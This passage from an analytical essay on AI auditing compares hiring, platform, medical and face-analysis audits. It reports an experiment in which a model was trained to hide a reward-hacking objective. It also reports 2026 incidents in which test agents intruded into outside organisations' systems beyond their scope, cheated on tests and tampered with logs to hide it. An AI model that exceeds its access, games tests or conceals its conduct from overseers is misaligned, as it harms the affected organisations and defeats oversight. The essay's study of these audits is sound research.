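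Inspections also seem to change later behaviour. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state inspected at random with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Publicity can spread the effect. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson found that one press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

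There is no comparable experiment in which some large companies went unaudited. Dyck and colleagues instead calculate how much deterrence would justify the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened US rules on audits and financial controls after Enron. They estimate that fraud cost shareholders $254bn in 2004, while complying with the Act cost companies $19.9bn a year. The Act would be worthwhile if it prevented about one fraud in ten.

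Deterrence works best against people who know they are doing wrong. An audit might stop our insurer's managers from pressing staff to cut rehabilitation stays short, since the managers would know what the auditors could find. It can't deter an error that the insurer doesn't know its system is making. The prospect of an audit could still lead the insurer to look for such errors first, but only if it thinks the auditors would recognise them.

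### What auditors of AI lack

Auditors of company accounts have detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. PIP's certifier had a specification that named the approved gel. These standards let a second examiner check whether the first did the job properly, though they don't prevent all disputes. Frontier AI still lacks criteria this detailed, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same developer and both defend their work.

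Many older audits also end in a physical measurement. Olken's engineers could dig up a road, and a laboratory can test an implant, without relying on the company's description of it. Auditors have nothing similar to measure when a rehabilitation stay is refused.

Older industries also have long records of what goes wrong. Crash investigators have published their findings for decades, and ACFE has collected more than 24,000 fraud cases since 1996. Auditors can use such records to decide where to look, and researchers can use them to learn which audits work. AI systems change so quickly that even a long record might be a poor guide to the next model. Auditors of AI can partly make up for this because, like the underwriters Trout describes, they can test a live system cheaply.

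## How well audits catch failures in AI

AI auditors have a short record. New York City began enforcing its requirement for bias audits of hiring software in July 2023, and the EU began requiring yearly audits of its largest online platforms a month later. Researchers have also tested medical software, face analysis systems and language models, sometimes without the developer's help.

### Hiring software in New York City

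New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces a person's decision. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each.

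The auditor mainly compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The women's rate of 15% divided by the men's rate of 20% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but it need not cover age or disability. A compliant audit could therefore miss the age discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

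Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let them decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits done under the law and found problems with, among other things, the reliability of the data and the choice of groups. Their company sells software for these audits, so it has an interest in the subject, but has also seen many of the results.

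Few employers published the required documents at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for them from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't substantially assist its decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

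The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to risktemplate-site.pages.dev's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of the violations, close to the 5% chance of enforcement in our insurer's case.

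The department depended heavily on complaints and received two in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* adds that when the state's auditors made 12 test calls, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would help only those applicants who know that software scored them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

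All these figures concern missing audits, summaries and notices. Nobody knows how many of the city's hiring tools are biased, or how many biased tools employers have fixed because of an audit.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of advertisements, and pay for a yearly outside audit of their compliance. The auditor judges each duty separately, and one failure makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

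Most of the first reports came out in November 2024. Auditors gave several of the largest platforms negative opinions, even though they found that the platforms met most of the duties. The auditors were more critical than the experience in Gujarat would suggest, since the platforms also chose and paid them. This may be because criticism on a single duty does a platform little harm when its competitors receive similar criticism.

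In the largest cases the regulator started first, so agreement between it and the auditors would be weak evidence that auditors can find faults by themselves. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, and into TikTok, AliExpress and Meta in the first half of 2024. In July 2024 it announced its preliminary view that X's blue check marks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers. It fined X €120m for these three faults in December 2025. X's first audit report appeared four months after the preliminary view, so the auditors could have read about the problems in the news.

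The auditor and the Commission may also disagree without either having made a mistake. Under the EU's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose a platform must handle users' complaints in a timely manner and has set itself a limit of seven days. The auditor can confirm that it meets the limit in 95% of cases, while the Commission may think seven days is too slow. Illinois's auditors will face much the same problem when they check whether a developer has followed its own framework.

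### A sepsis alarm and three face classifiers

Outsiders have had clearer successes where they could compare an AI system's output with a known answer. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, made the tool, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. The researchers examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

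Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis prediction tool gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert setting they tested, the tool would have raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

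The researchers didn't need Epic's cooperation because the hospital was a customer and already held the scores and the medical records. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the tool to the hospital, which Epic advises customers to do. In 2022 Epic released a new version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients.

Later work by another Michigan team showed that a tool's score can depend heavily on which part of the hospital stay the examiner measures. Over the whole stay, the original tool scored 0.87. The score fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. The tool was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An auditor who used the whole stay could have passed a tool that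 gave doctors almost no early warning.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had even less access for *Gender Shades* (2018). They sent photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but all did far worse on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies the first audit had not named.

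| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all improved, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the three had before the publicity. Some of the improvement may be specific to these photographs, since the companies knew which ones the researchers used. The comparison is still good evidence that naming a company can make it fix a fault, even without a law or a lawsuit.

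Both products have since changed in ways these tests did not measure. Microsoft stopped offering gender classification in its general face service in 2022, so the original audit is now mostly useful as an example of method. It needed only queries because it used photographs of known politicians, for whom the right answers were already available.

### A fault planted on purpose

Auditors of language models usually don't know what faults there are to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by planting a fault in a model themselves. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, gave the language model invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate.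 They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to hide this. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. They knew the model might have a concerning objective but not what it was.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internals and its training data | All three found the objective |
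| One | Queries only | Did not find it |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal calculations. The exercise can't show which kind of access mattered more, because there were only four teams and the same three had access to both the internals and the data. The researchers later found that some ways of querying the model could also expose the objective, without any other access. For example, the model had learned to hide the objective when answering as an assistant, but could reveal it when asked to write the user's side of a conversation.

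The task was easier than a real audit in one important respect, because the training data contained documents describing the quirks, which a team could find. If a model developed an unwanted aim by itself, its training data might contain no such documents.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. In July 2025 it reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents may well do better.

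### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, has examined Anthropic more than once. Anthropic publishes risk reports estimating the danger from its own models. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating Anthropic's research (METR, 2026).

In its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

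In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples in the private version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

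The review was lightweight. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report, so they mostly judged whether the company's argument was coherent. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The November work went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

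Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but had no external answer to check this against.

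METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Readers of the public report would have been unlikely to guess how close the figure was to two, though the wording was not clearly false.

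Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to this conclusion, but Anthropic didn't give it as the reason.

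METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

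Anthropic removed nothing from a review based on a single document, but removed most of the key evidence from one based on eleven weeks of access. When auditors get better access, readers may often see less of the evidence, because the most informative evidence is also the most commercially valuable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that publishing the evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and that investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence.

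Where a developer has a good reason for secrecy, a second team could examine the same evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. This would be equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, though two teams could honestly interpret the same uncertain data differently.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from four developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody planted these incidents, so they are a harder test of oversight.

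The largest known incident began with an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the US Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Auditors who relied on those logs might have missed the cheating.

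OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three intrusions. The scan missed another set of transcripts, from tests with internet access, that contained a fourth intrusion from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering files to give METR. In this case, preparing for an outside examination helped the company find an intrusion before the examiners had read any of the files.

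CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) cover the intrusions that Meta and Google confirmed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers another OpenAI case.

| Incident | Who found or confirmed it | Time until disclosure | Earlier warning from an audit |
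|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's security team; OpenAI says it noticed too | Less than a month | None known |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI confirmed it | About three months until the government knew | None known |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Months | None known |
| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model, January | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | About eight months | None known |
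| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | Public on August 4 | None known |
| Meta model at another company | Meta confirmed it | Public in August | None known |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | Google confirmed it | Public by September | None known |

Outside evaluators had already run a pilot assessment with all four developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covered agents that the companies used internally, but the best-documented intrusions came from security tests. METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The January intrusion had happened by then, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it.

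Outside testing also contributed to the problem. One evaluation partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four intrusions occurred, and a misconfiguration connected those tests to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Evaluators need strong safeguards of their own when they switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do.

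An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of Anthropic's first three intrusions, assuming each took up one transcript. But an auditor who tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have discovered the faulty connection within minutes, though apparently nobody had checked for it.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet. Andrew Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, and Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators. Their claim seems right for Anthropic's intrusions, which went undetected for months. It is less convincing for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had noticed the attack and could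 have published what it knew. A licensed auditor might also have missed the incidents, unless its job included checking how evaluation partners set up their tests.

The consequences so far have come from outside the audit system. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California in September, seeking a court order against further intrusions rather than damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

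### Failures that are missing from the table

The table includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing that policymakers don't know the full scale of the problem because many incidents may never become public. A developer that finds two of its 20 intrusions will look better than one that finds all four of its own. Anthropic's four intrusions therefore don't show that its models misbehave more than others, since it has searched unusually hard.

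After discovering the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. Its chance of catching a similar intrusion is probably higher than 47%, because at that rate it would have caught all four only about 5% of the time. But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The search might be much worse at finding an intrusion that left no public web address in the transcript, and a Claude reviewer could share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

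The incidents are good evidence that existing checks let serious failures through, but they can't provide a detection rate, because nobody has counted the failures that stayed hidden or those that auditors prevented.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Access | Independence | Recognisable error | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Varies, and the auditor decides what to examine | Employer or vendor usually chooses and pays | Unequal selection rates, but no pass mark | Small fines that the city rarely sought |
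| EU platform audits | Broad, including staff and documents | Platform chooses and pays | Clear for some duties, disputed for others | A required response, and possible large fines from the Commission |
| Epic's sepsis tool | Scores and full medical records | Researchers at a customer hospital | Yes, sepsis appears in the records | Publicity, followed by a new version |
| Gender Shades | Queries only | Researchers the companies didn't hire | Yes, the right answers were known | Publicity, followed by large improvements |
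| Planted objective | Internals and training data for three of four teams | The developer's researchers set the task | Yes, they had planted it | None, since it was an exercise |
| METR's November work | Staff and extensive internal data | Unpaid, but Anthropic controlled access and redactions | Partly, where public and private statements differed | A more cautious public picture, with much of the evidence hidden |
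| British test of Claude Mythos 5 | Direct use of the model without its usual safeguards | Government body | Yes, the actions affected real systems | The institute stopped allowing internet access by default |

The success of audits seems to have depended more on whether the error was recognisable than on how much access the auditors had. Gender Shades measured a fault to within a few percentage points using only photographs and queries, while METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and ended with a range from 1.3 to three. The planted objective is the main example of access making a difference, and those researchers also knew what a correct answer would look like.

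The thoroughness of an audit had little effect on its consequences. Microsoft cut its errors by more than 90% after a test that any customer could have run. In New York, where the law requires an audit and sets fines, the city examined 32 companies and found one at fault.
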